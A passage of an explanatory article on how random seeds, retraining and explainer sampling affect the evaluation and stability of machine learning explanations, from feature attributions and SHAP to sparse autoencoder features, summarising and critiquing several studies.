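# Repeated training runs and single runs in the evaluation of machine learning explanations

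## What is measured when explanations are evaluated, and where does chance enter?

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, or of what the model's internal parts represent. Researchers have built methods to produce explanations because neural networks compute their outputs from millions or billions of weights, numbers that mean little to a human reader. One popular method, feature attribution, gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) a number for its influence on one output. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, a feature attribution might rank the applicant's savings and employment history as the most influential features.

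An explanation can be convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output). They argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the model and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore compute quality scores, which are numbers that rate explanations by a mechanical test, and compare methods and models by their average scores. Computing these averages involves a series of steps, and chance affects most of them.

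### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team wants a classifier that sorts press articles into news and opinion, and wants to know how faithful the explanations of its outputs are. In a similar real case, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert and colleagues (2024) trained the French language model CamemBERT to classify journalism, using 8,000 texts. They repeated the training 200 times, each time with a different seed, the number that fixes the output of a random number generator.

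The team first splits its labelled articles, usually at random, into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set. A different split would produce a different model and test it on different articles. The team then chooses the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. A random search picks candidate settings at random. A grid search has no random step, but someone has to choose the grid's range and spacing, and Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, count that choice as a source of variation too. They simulated this variation by shifting the grid slightly from one search to the next.

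When the team trains a model, chance enters through the initial weights, the order of the training articles, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Text classifiers, however, are usually made by fine-tuning. The team takes a language model already trained on a large body of text, adds a small output layer (the classification head) and trains briefly on the task, so only the head starts from random values. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models for each of their datasets, using one seed to control the data order, the dropout and the head's initial weights.

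Changing the fine-tuning seed does not change the seed used to pretrain the model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) varied the pretraining seed by training 25 copies of the language model BERT with different initial weights and data orders. Each copy took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, which partly explains why few teams repeat pretraining.

Some randomness can remain even when every seed is fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues ran 200 trainings with all seeds fixed to measure the remaining numerical noise. They could not make their image-segmentation pipeline fully reproducible, and noticed that different models of graphics processor gave different results. At a small scale, this noise can be absent. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small game-playing agents on one laptop processor and got bit-for-bit identical weights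 when re-running a seed.

The outcome is one trained model, a fixed set of weights. The team then picks n test articles, the instances, and produces a feature attribution for each. Loncour and colleagues kept only equivalent models, meaning models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and explained only texts to which all their models gave the same label. Selecting texts this way keeps disagreements over the label out of the comparison of explanations, but it also limits the result to articles that the runs agree on, which are probably the easier ones.

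Some explainers add chance of their own, and others do not. Loncour and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the words. This calculation is deterministic, so the same weights and article always give the same numbers. SHAP, another widely used method, usually relies on sampling. It is based on a feature's Shapley value, which is the weighted average change in output when the feature joins a subset of the others, taken over all subsets. With d features, there are 2^(d−1) subsets for each feature, too many to go through in practice. Common implementations also fill in the features a subset leaves out with values from a background set, which is drawn at random from the training data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore give every execution two seeds, one for training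 and model selection and one for the explainer, and can vary either while the other stays fixed. A catalogue of explanation metrics at DFKI, the German research centre for AI, includes a check that regenerates explanations for the same input and model, and lists it as necessary only for nondeterministic methods.

Last comes the score. DeYoung and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, define comprehensiveness as the drop in the probability of the predicted class once the top-ranked words are gone:

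$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j for text x, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without the words r. Suppose the classifier gives an article a 0.92 probability of being opinion, and 0.55 after the team deletes the top words. The score is the difference, 0.37. A large drop suggests that the words influenced the output, and a negative score means that the model gave class j a higher probability without them. A companion score, sufficiency, keeps only the top words, so a small drop is the good result. Because the result depends heavily on how many words are deleted, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the deletion for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and average the scores. The team then averages over its n articles to get its quality score.

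Deleting words gives the training seed another way to affect the score. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a text with words missing, or replaced by a neutral token, is generally unlike the training data. Training has not fixed the model's output for such a text, so the output depends partly on the initial weights and other chance features of the run. Their example is a classifier that learns sentiment from single dictionary words. When the scorer replaces the word with a mask token, it compares the output for the word with the output for a mask alone, which never occurred in training. A score can therefore depend on the training seed even when the scorer is deterministic. Some scorers also add randomness of their own, for instance by sampling replacement words.

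### The score as a sum

Let $y_{rik}$ be the score of instance i under the model from training run r, the k-th time the team scores it. A standard way to take it apart is

$$y_{rik} = \mu + a_r + b_i + (ab)_{ri} + e_{rik}$$

Reveron-Fonseca applies this model to agents tested on many maps, with maps replacing instances and task success replacing the faithfulness score. The model comes from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics long used for test scores and ratings.

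The overall mean μ is the average over all the runs that the training method could produce and all the instances. The run effect $a_r$ is the amount by which run r raises or lowers the score on every instance equally. The instance effect $b_i$ is the amount by which article i raises or lowers the score under every run. Some articles score high under any run, perhaps because a single phrase is enough to classify them. The run-by-instance effect $(ab)_{ri}$ is the deviation of run r on article i that the run and instance effects don't explain. Scoring noise $e_{rik}$ is the change that appears when the team scores the same trained model on the same article again with another scoring seed. By assumption, the effects average zero and are independent, and each has its own variance. Estimating those variances requires several runs and repeated scoring.

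*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two linear models that take four features, each on (1) or off (0). The first model adds the features with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all four features on, both models output 1.0, and each feature's exact attribution equals its weight. To score the explanations, the features are switched off one after another, largest attribution first, and the drop from 1.0 is averaged over the four steps. The first model scores 0.75 and the second 0.90, although both explanations are perfect. The second scores higher because its output depends mostly on one feature. Edin and colleagues name randomness among the possible causes of such differences between models.

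With a single input, nobody can tell a run effect from a run-by-instance effect. Adding a second input, with the third feature off, and repeating the arithmetic gives four scores:

| | All features on | Third feature off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.7375 |
| Second model | 0.900 | 0.275 | 0.5875 |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.500 | 0.6625 |

We can treat the two models as two runs of one training method. The overall mean is 0.6625, and the run effects are +0.075 for the first model and −0.075 for the second. The instance effects are +0.1625 for the first input and −0.1625 for the second. Adding the mean, run effect and instance effect gives 0.90 for the first model on the first input, but its actual score is 0.75. The difference of −0.15 is the run-by-instance effect, which is twice the size of the run effect. Scoring noise is zero because nothing in the scoring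 is random. A team that looked only at the first input would rank the second model higher, although the first model has the higher mean over both inputs.

Disagreement between the explanations of two runs does not by itself show that the explanation method is unfaithful. In the example, the two linear models give the same output on the first input (though not on the second) but compute it differently, and both attributions are correct. This bears on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind much work on faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, a method that gave different explanations for two models with the same predictions would be unfaithful.

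Now average the scores of one run over its n instances:

$$\bar{y}_r = \mu + a_r + \bar{b} + \overline{(ab)}_r + \bar{e}_r$$

As n grows, the last three terms shrink towards zero, but the run effect does not, because it is the same on every instance.

The equation has no separate term for the explainer's seed, so the workflow determines which term includes the variation from that seed. If the team generates a new explanation each time it scores, the variation counts as scoring noise. If it generates each explanation once and stores it, the random draw is fixed for that run and article, and the variation becomes part of the run-by-instance effect. If all the articles in a run share one SHAP background set, part of the variation is common to them and cannot be distinguished from a run effect. A design with separate seeds for training and explanation avoids this ambiguity. *On the importance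 of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) uses a similar design to study the removal of chosen training examples from a trained model, splitting the variance of a metric into a part from the training seed and a part from the seed of the removal step.

### Trained models and training methods

Whether the run effect counts as an error depends on the claim. "The explanations of this classifier have a mean comprehensiveness of 0.4" is a claim about one trained model. The weights are fixed, so the quantity to estimate is $\mu + a_r$, which includes the run effect. Only the choice of instances and the scoring vary, or only the scoring if the claim is limited to those n articles. A bank that must account for the decisions of the one model it deployed needs this kind of claim, and the other models it might have trained are irrelevant.

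"Fine-tuning one way gives more faithful explanations than fine-tuning another way" is a claim about training methods. A training method is a recipe of architecture, data and settings that produces a different trained model each time someone follows it. The claim has to cover runs that could have happened but didn't, so the quantity of interest is now μ, and $a_r$ is an error.

Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction between the artifact and the procedure that created it. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) distinguishes evaluating systems from evaluating methods. It also warns against relying on a shared seed to cancel out chance when comparing two methods, because the same seed can affect the resulting models very differently and may favor one method but not the other.

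Bouthillier and colleagues wrote their framework for people who control the training. They state in section 6 that it does not apply when models are simply given, for instance bought through an API or entered in a competition, because the test data are then the only source of variation. Even then, explanation scores can also vary because the explainer and the scorer may draw random numbers.

A claim about a method also has to state what the recipe holds fixed. If everyone will use the same training data, *Good practices* allows an evaluation to keep that data fixed, provided that the claim is only about training on it. If the hyperparameters or the pretrained model are held fixed, the claim has to be limited in the same way.

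| Source of chance | Terms it can move | Varies in a claim about a trained model | Varies in a claim about a training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and split | Run, run-by-instance | No | Yes, unless the claim names the data |
| Hyperparameter search | Run, run-by-instance | No | Yes, unless the claim names the settings |
| Pretraining seed | Run, run-by-instance | No | Yes, unless the claim names the pretrained model |
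| Initial weights, data order, dropout | Run, run-by-instance | No | Yes |
| Numerical noise in training | Run, run-by-instance | No | Yes |
| Choice of instances | Instance, run-by-instance | Yes, unless the claim names the instances | Yes, unless the claim names the instances |
| Explainer's sampling | Depends on the workflow | Yes | Yes |
| Scorer's sampling | Scoring noise | Yes | Yes |

Some explanation tools are themselves trained, so the distinction between single and repeated runs applies to them too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers on the way to an output, as a sparse sum of feature directions, meaning that only a few are active at a time. The hope is that each direction stands for something a person can name. Even when the language model under study is fixed, the SAE has its own training seed.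 "This SAE contains a direction for legal language" and "SAEs of this type find a direction for legal language" are therefore different claims about the same language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses four SAE variants, three training seeds for each and nine snapshots from every training run, so it can compare the variance between variants with the variance between seeds and the fluctuation within a run.

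## How much do explanations change when the same model is trained again?

When researchers retrain a model with a new seed, its explanations sometimes stay almost the same and sometimes overlap with the originals little more than they would by chance. The amount of change depends on the task, the type of model, the explanation method and the similarity measure.

### Measuring the similarity of two explanations

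The simplest way to compare two feature attributions is to look only at the features with the highest numbers. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, take the top 25 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) from each explanation and compute the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either:

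$$J = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_1 \cup s_2|}$$

In a text of 20 tokens, each set contains five. If the sets share three tokens, they contain seven different tokens in total, so J is 3/7, or 0.43. Two sets picked at random from a long text would have a J of about 0.14. The measure does not depend on how tokens are ranked within the top quarter or below it.

Spearman's rank correlation compares how two explanations rank all the features. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. It counts unimportant features as much as important ones, although the order of the unimportant ones is often close to arbitrary.

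Both measures compare explanations in pairs, and 100 training runs make 4,950 pairs. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert of UCLouvain in Belgium instead compare each run with an average. They arrange the scores for one text in a table with a row for each run and a column for each word. They set aside a tenth of the rows, average the rest word by word, and correlate each row they set aside with that average. They repeat this until every row has been set aside once, then average the correlations to get the mean correlation with the mean explanation.

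The group had earlier used a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal S is the variance of the mean explanation across words, so it is large when some words clearly matter more than others. The noise N is the variance of a word's score across runs, averaged over the words. Bogaert and colleagues abandoned the ratio S/N as their main measure because it can miss a disagreement about which words matter. A made-up text of four words and two runs shows why:

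| | Scores in run 1 | Scores in run 2 | Mean explanation | S/N | Correlations with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Case B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.25 | 0.60 and 0.87 |

The two runs put the words in the same order in case A but not in case B. The ratio is the same in both cases because the mean explanation is the same and each word's score differs by 2 between the runs. The correlation is correctly lower in case B.

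In case A, run 1 gives every word two points more than run 2, but the correlation is still 1 because it doesn't measure constant differences between runs. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at box plots of each word's scores. They chose the correlation over the ratio partly for statistical reasons. The ratio is biased, because errors in estimating the mean explanation count as signal, and it tends to infinity as the noise approaches zero. The correlation has neither problem, and a standard transformation gives it a confidence interval.

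A correlation between two runs can't be compared directly with a correlation between one run and the mean of many runs. The second is higher because averaging removes most of the noise. If every pair of runs correlates at ρ, each run correlates with the mean of many others at about √ρ, so a correlation of 0.7 with the mean corresponds to only about 0.49 between two runs.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

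Zafar and colleagues combined four pretrained language encoders, including BERT, with four datasets of headlines, film reviews and biographies, and trained each resulting classifier twice. The two models in a pair started from the same pretrained encoder and differed only in the initial values of the layers on top. For comparison, they also made an "untrained" model by replacing the first model's top layers with random ones. They compared trained pairs only on texts that both models gave the same label.

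Three of their explanation methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes. Saliency takes the gradient at the input itself, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients averages it along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The fourth, KernelSHAP, is a version of SHAP that relies on sampling. The Jaccard similarities below are averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset:

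| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" model |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

A similarity of 0.68 means two models share about four fifths of their top tokens, which is far above chance. The second column is more troubling because, for saliency, a trained model's explanations were as similar to those of a model with random top layers as to those of the retrained model. The two cases differed clearly only for KernelSHAP.

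However, this comparison is a weaker test than the word "untrained" suggests, because the "untrained" model kept the first model's entire encoder. Gradients with respect to the input pass through the encoder, so some similarity was to be expected. The study also used only two training runs for each combination and did not separate KernelSHAP's sampling noise from the effect of retraining.

The UCLouvain group used many more runs and far fewer texts. The 200 CamemBERT models in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* ranged in accuracy from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. The 100 most accurate lay between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent, a spread that was not statistically significant on 1,000 test articles, so the researchers treated them as equivalent. With a larger test set, smaller differences in accuracy would be significant and fewer models would count as equivalent.

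The researchers then took two news passages of about 50 tokens each. They split the 100 explanations of each passage into two halves, joined the explanations in each half into one long list, and correlated the two lists, repeating this with 10,000 different splits. The correlation was 0.15 for the first passage (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23) and 0.42 for the second (0.35 to 0.49). Using all 200 models gave 0.15 and 0.39, so the less accurate models did not cause the disagreement.

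With many runs, this correlation approaches S/(S + N). A value of 0.15 therefore means that the runs share about 15 per cent of the variance in token scores, while the other 85 per cent changes from run to run. Two passages are too few to establish a typical value, but the gap between them shows that the correlation depends heavily on the text.

A reader could also see the disagreement in individual explanations. For one news article, the explanations for the models from two seeds emphasized punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation for the model from a third seed emphasized nouns for political actors, such as "parties" and "government". All three models classified the article correctly.

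Explanations vary less between training runs when fewer weights are trained. Bogaert and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with training only the classification head, with the encoder frozen. For a 51-word text, they kept the seven highest-scoring words of each explanation. Across 100 seeds, these top words included only ten different words in total for the models with frozen encoders, but most of the words in the text for the fine-tuned models.

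Loncour and colleagues looked for properties of the task that make explanations more or less stable, measuring stability by the mean correlation with the mean explanation. They started with an artificial task of ten-word sentences, where sentences in one class always contained the name "John" and those in the other "James". All their models reached perfect accuracy, and the explanations of 100 models agreed almost completely, giving a high score only to the name. When the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence and trained new models, agreement fell slightly, and the drop was statistically significant for all but one of the 80 texts.

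The next experiment kept "John" in the first class and replaced "James" with a random word. The models could still classify perfectly, but only the absence of "John" now distinguished the second class. The mean correlation for that class fell to around 0.7.

In their last comparison, Loncour and colleagues used real texts. One task was to tell astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, and the other was to tell news from opinion in the French press. The difference in stability was the largest of the three experiments. They think this is because the two sciences use distinctive words, while news and opinion differ more subtly. They acknowledge that the press articles were also longer and in another language, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the task.

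### Identical labels, different gradients

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two models can always predict the same label and still have gradients that differ almost without limit.

Let a classifier H label each input by the sign of a score h(x). Let g be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function, however unrelated to the task. Then for any distance ε, however small, there is a second classifier with a score ĥ that gives every input the same label as H and satisfies

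$$\nabla \hat{h}(x) = \nabla g(x)$$

at every input more than ε/2 away from H's decision boundary.

The proof constructs ĥ from g by adding a constant wherever H's label is positive, large enough to make the result positive, and subtracting a constant wherever the label is negative, large enough to make the result negative. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change gradients, so ĥ has the same gradients as g except in a thin strip along the boundary, where it has to cross zero.

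The theorem covers agreement on labels only. If two models also gave the same score to every input, their gradients would be the same. Nor does the theorem show that ordinary training produces such pairs, which is why Black and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of five tabular datasets they trained 500 models with different initial weights, drew 24 of them, and compared the saliency maps of all 276 pairs. They repeated this with models that differed by one training example instead. The table gives the average share of the top five features that two explanations had in common:

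| Dataset | Same input, new initial weights | Same input, one training example changed | Different inputs, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan risk) | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Seizure (epilepsy) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin (drug dosing) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit (default) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The last column is a useful baseline because some features rank high for nearly every input. On the Seizure data, two models' explanations of the same input shared slightly fewer top features than one model's explanations of two unrelated inputs. This disagreement was not apparent from the models' accuracy, which averaged about 97.5 per cent. On the Adult data, however, the models agreed on about four of the top five features.

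On German Credit, at least one pair of models predicted different labels for 57 per cent of the test inputs, which may account for part of the disagreement about features.

### Training seeds, explainer seeds and types of model

Explanations can also change without retraining. Hwang and colleagues set separate seeds for training and for the SHAP explainer. In one example, they ran SHAP twice on a fixed model's confident refusal of a loan, and the top three features from the two runs did not overlap. They were savings, employment and credit duration in one run, and checking account, existing credit lines and credit history in the other.

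Hwang and colleagues used six types of model to test whether the training seed or the explainer seed causes more disagreement between explanations. The training seed caused most of it on two small datasets, with 988 and 392 records, but the explainer seed did on a dataset of 45,960 records. They suggest that a large training set makes the trained models more alike, while SHAP's background sample still has only 100 records. They add that such a sample is too coarse for high-dimensional data, but this is doubtful as an explanation because the large dataset had only 8 features, while one of the small ones had 16 and a background sample of the same size.

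The "training" seed also covered model selection, so some of the variation attributed to it may come from the choice of hyperparameters. Separating training variation from the explainer's noise is still useful. A team can average out the explainer's noise by running SHAP repeatedly on the same model, which takes little compute compared with retraining, but this won't remove the differences between trained models.

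The measure of similarity also affected the conclusion. Explanations looked stable when compared by the distances between their SHAP values, but the sets of top features changed about as much as in rankings that the researchers had randomly scrambled around a common order. Several features often had nearly equal scores, so tiny fluctuations could reorder them. This also happened with confident predictions, because their SHAP values were smaller overall and small changes could still swap features.

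Changing the type of model alters explanations more than changing the seed, at least for some models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on each of 24 datasets. On inputs to which all five models gave the same label, the SHAP rankings of two tree-based models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. This gap depends partly on the explainer. With LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, it shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 on the five datasets tested.

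The paper goes further and claims that training randomness contributes nothing. It bases this on a controlled test in which XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, gave a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 between seeds on all 20 datasets. But the correlation was probably perfect because changing the seed didn't affect training. With default settings, XGBoost uses every row and column of the data, so two seeds should produce the same model.

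In the same paper, the seed does matter for neural networks. Explanations from two networks trained with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for a network and a tree-based or linear model. Changing a network's seed therefore reduced agreement nearly as much as switching to a different type of model.

### What varied in EvoXplain

Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, reports that even logistic regression produces several distinct explanations when trained repeatedly on the same data. This would be striking, because logistic regression is one of the simplest models in use and has a reputation for being transparent.

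Bensmail split a breast cancer dataset of 569 tumours, each with 30 measurements, into training and test sets in ten ways and trained 1,000 models on each split. Each model's overall explanation was the average of its absolute SHAP values over the test set. In every split, a clustering algorithm found two groups among the 1,000 explanations. The two groups of models had about the same accuracy.

Ordinary retraining cannot produce this variation. The training objective of logistic regression with a fixed L2 penalty on large weights is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point. Every run that reaches that point arrives at the same weights, whatever the seed. The solver Bensmail used was also deterministic.

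Bensmail reports varying C, which controls the strength of the penalty, between 0.01 and 100 across runs. In a control experiment with C fixed at 1, all 1,000 runs in every split fell into one group. The logistic regression in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* also converged to the same solution every time.

The runs are therefore points along a curve. On a given split, C determines the weights, and for a linear model the weights determine the SHAP values:

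$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature j and $\bar{x}_j$ is its average value. Bensmail's plots show a smooth arc, with C rising from one end to the other.

Finding two groups on an arc is limited evidence that the explanations form distinct groups. Bensmail let the algorithm choose any number of groups from two to eight, and allowed a single group only when the explanations were nearly identical. The algorithm chose the number using the silhouette score, which compares distances within groups to distances between them and has a maximum of 1. Bensmail's scores were high, at 0.76 to 0.82, but even points spread evenly along a straight line score about 0.6 when the line is cut in half.

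The abstract nevertheless states that hyperparameter variation does not explain the differences. Bensmail's evidence is a table in which both groups cover almost the full range of C and have similar averages. The table is hard to reconcile with the smooth arc and contradicts the control experiment. The group averages run from 10.0 to 14.6, roughly what random assignment of runs to groups would produce, since values of C spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100 have a mean of about 10.9. An error in matching the runs to their values of C could produce such a table, but this is only a guess.

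The remaining result measures a different source of chance, the tuning of C. A team that tunes C can end up at different points on the curve, and its explanations will vary accordingly, as can its predictions. In one split, representative models from the two groups gave the same malignant tumour a 0.72 and a 0.04 probability of being malignant. Bensmail's random forest experiments do involve randomness in training, but the hyperparameters also varied, so the effects of the two sources cannot be separated.

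### Bad explanations or different models?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when equally accurate models receive different explanations. Zafar and colleagues think the explanation methods may be failing. They cite implementation invariance, a principle Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, under which two models that give the same output for every input should receive the same explanation. Black and colleagues think different attributions suggest that the models reach their predictions in different ways.

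Much of the dispute is about what counts as the same model. The pairs of models that Zafar and colleagues compared gave the same label to most test texts, but implementation invariance applies only to models that give the same output for every possible input. The theorem of Black and colleagues shows that models can agree on labels and still differ greatly, so the results of Zafar and colleagues do not establish that any method violates the principle.

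There is good evidence that the models often differ. Saliency maps are exact gradients, so when two maps differ, the models respond differently to small changes in the input, although one can still question whether a gradient is a good explanation of a decision. The "John" and "James" experiment also supports this conclusion. When only one word could separate the classes, layer-wise relevance propagation gave nearly identical explanations for 100 models, so the method does not by itself make explanations vary. But Zafar and colleagues note that a real text, such as a favourable film review, may contain several words of praise, any of which could support the label, and different models may rely on different ones.

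Other disagreement comes from the explanation method. Hwang and colleagues changed only the explainer's seed in one comparison, so the disagreement there came entirely from SHAP's approximation. The class without "John" is defined by a missing word, but relevance propagation can only score words that are present. All the models may have learned the same rule and still received different explanations, because these scores can't express it. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* proposes the more general hypothesis that scores for single words may be too simple for a model that uses many kinds of features, and that this mismatch may amplify the randomness of training. The paper suggests testing whether smaller models are less sensitive.

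Agreement between runs does not show that an explanation reflects what a model learned, either. In experiments by Zafar and colleagues, saliency was slightly more stable across training runs than KernelSHAP, yet it barely distinguished a trained model from one with random top layers. An explanation can be stable because it reflects what all the models share, such as the text or the pretrained encoder, and misses what each of them learned.

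A more direct test would compare explanations with behaviour. If one model's explanation ranks the word "disaster" first and another's ranks it near the bottom, researchers could delete the word and measure how far each model's output falls. The first model's output should fall further if both explanations are faithful, so if both outputs fall equally, at least one explanation is probably wrong. Hase and colleagues' objection to deleting words applies to this test too.

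Differences in explanations between training runs matter to anyone affected by a model's decision. The CamemBERT researchers imagine an automated trial in which equally accurate models give a defendant many different explanations of the judgment, and they argue that presenting only one would be at least partly arbitrary. If that explanation is faithful to the model that made the judgment, however, the arbitrary step was choosing that model over equally accurate ones. The defendant could fairly object to that choice, but a better explanation method would not fix it. The court would need a better method if the explanation were unfaithful.

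### Averaging over several models

Combining models in an ensemble can make explanations vary less between training runs. Black and colleagues trained several models with different seeds, let them vote on the label, and averaged their attributions. Larger ensembles had average attributions that were more similar to each other, and ensembling on average doubled the agreement on key measures. Averaging works because each model's deviations partly cancel out.

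Their selective ensembles also abstain when a statistical test finds no significant majority for the leading label. At the usual 5 per cent level, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25 per cent of the time if each vote were a fair coin toss. Ensembles of 20 models abstained on about 17 per cent of inputs in the German Credit dataset and less than 4 per cent in each of the others. The method limits to 5 per cent the chance of returning a label other than the one the training method most often produces, but this guarantee does not extend to attributions.

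Averaging explanations also changes which system they describe. The gradient of an average score is the average of the gradients, so an averaged saliency map is exactly right for a system that averages its members' scores. A bank can use the map to explain its decisions if it deploys that system, but not if it deploys only one of the members.

Bensmail objects to averaging even as a summary, because the average can be a "ghost explanation" that matches no trained model. In the logistic regression experiment, the average fell in a sparsely populated region between the two groups, as expected, because the average of points along an arc generally lies off the arc. The average can still describe the training method correctly, because a mean over runs need not match any single run. But it doesn't show whether the runs scatter around it or form separate groups. For the French news article, averaging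 the three explanations would spread the emphasis over both punctuation and political nouns, a pattern that none of the three models showed.

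## Do trained explanation tools find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as a sparse sum of feature directions. Unlike saliency maps and SHAP, it needs training of its own, so retraining it may produce different features.

An SAE has two parts, an encoder that computes how strongly each feature is active and a decoder that stores the features' directions. Researchers call the set of features a dictionary. A ReLU SAE keeps most features at zero by penalizing their total strength, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

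### Matching the features of two SAEs

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 of one SAE has no link to feature 12 of another. Researchers first have to pair them up. The usual method looks for the one-to-one pairing σ with the highest average cosine similarity:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(a_i, b_{\sigma(i)})$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the directions of the n features in each SAE. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this matching once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

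Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of a small language model's activations, rarely have a cosine above 0.1. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no pair reached 0.7.

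A stricter cut-off always lowers the share of matched features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) varied the cut-off for several types of SAE and found that this changed the shares but not the ranking of the types. Lim and colleagues tried a cut-off fitted to each dictionary, because almost no features matched at k = 256. This raised the matched share with k = 256 from at most 4.4 per cent to at most 15 per cent, still far below the 66 per cent or more at smaller k.

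Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the average cosine instead of using a cut-off. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a counterpart about 37 degrees away, so it does not show that 80 per cent of the features are shared.

The cosine between two features' directions also does not measure when the features are active. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together. Suppose one SAE has a feature for legal language, and another has two features with that same direction, one active on statutes and one on court rulings. One-to-one matching could match only one of those two to the legal-language feature. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport to divide each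 feature's weight among several counterparts.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, with SAEs of about 33,000 features, the figure was 42 per cent. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

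Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced it. TopK SAEs on GPT-2 overlapped less than ReLU SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues later also found a ReLU SAE to be more stable, but it reproduced only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia 160M, where TopK SAEs had the highest average cosine similarity, about 0.80, and ReLU SAEs scored lower. The results may conflict partly because Song and colleagues tuned each type of SAE for consistency and averaged over the whole dictionary, which in the ReLU SAE included many features that were hardly ever active.

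Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the same features will recur. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched.

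### Why a dictionary of 15 features was stable

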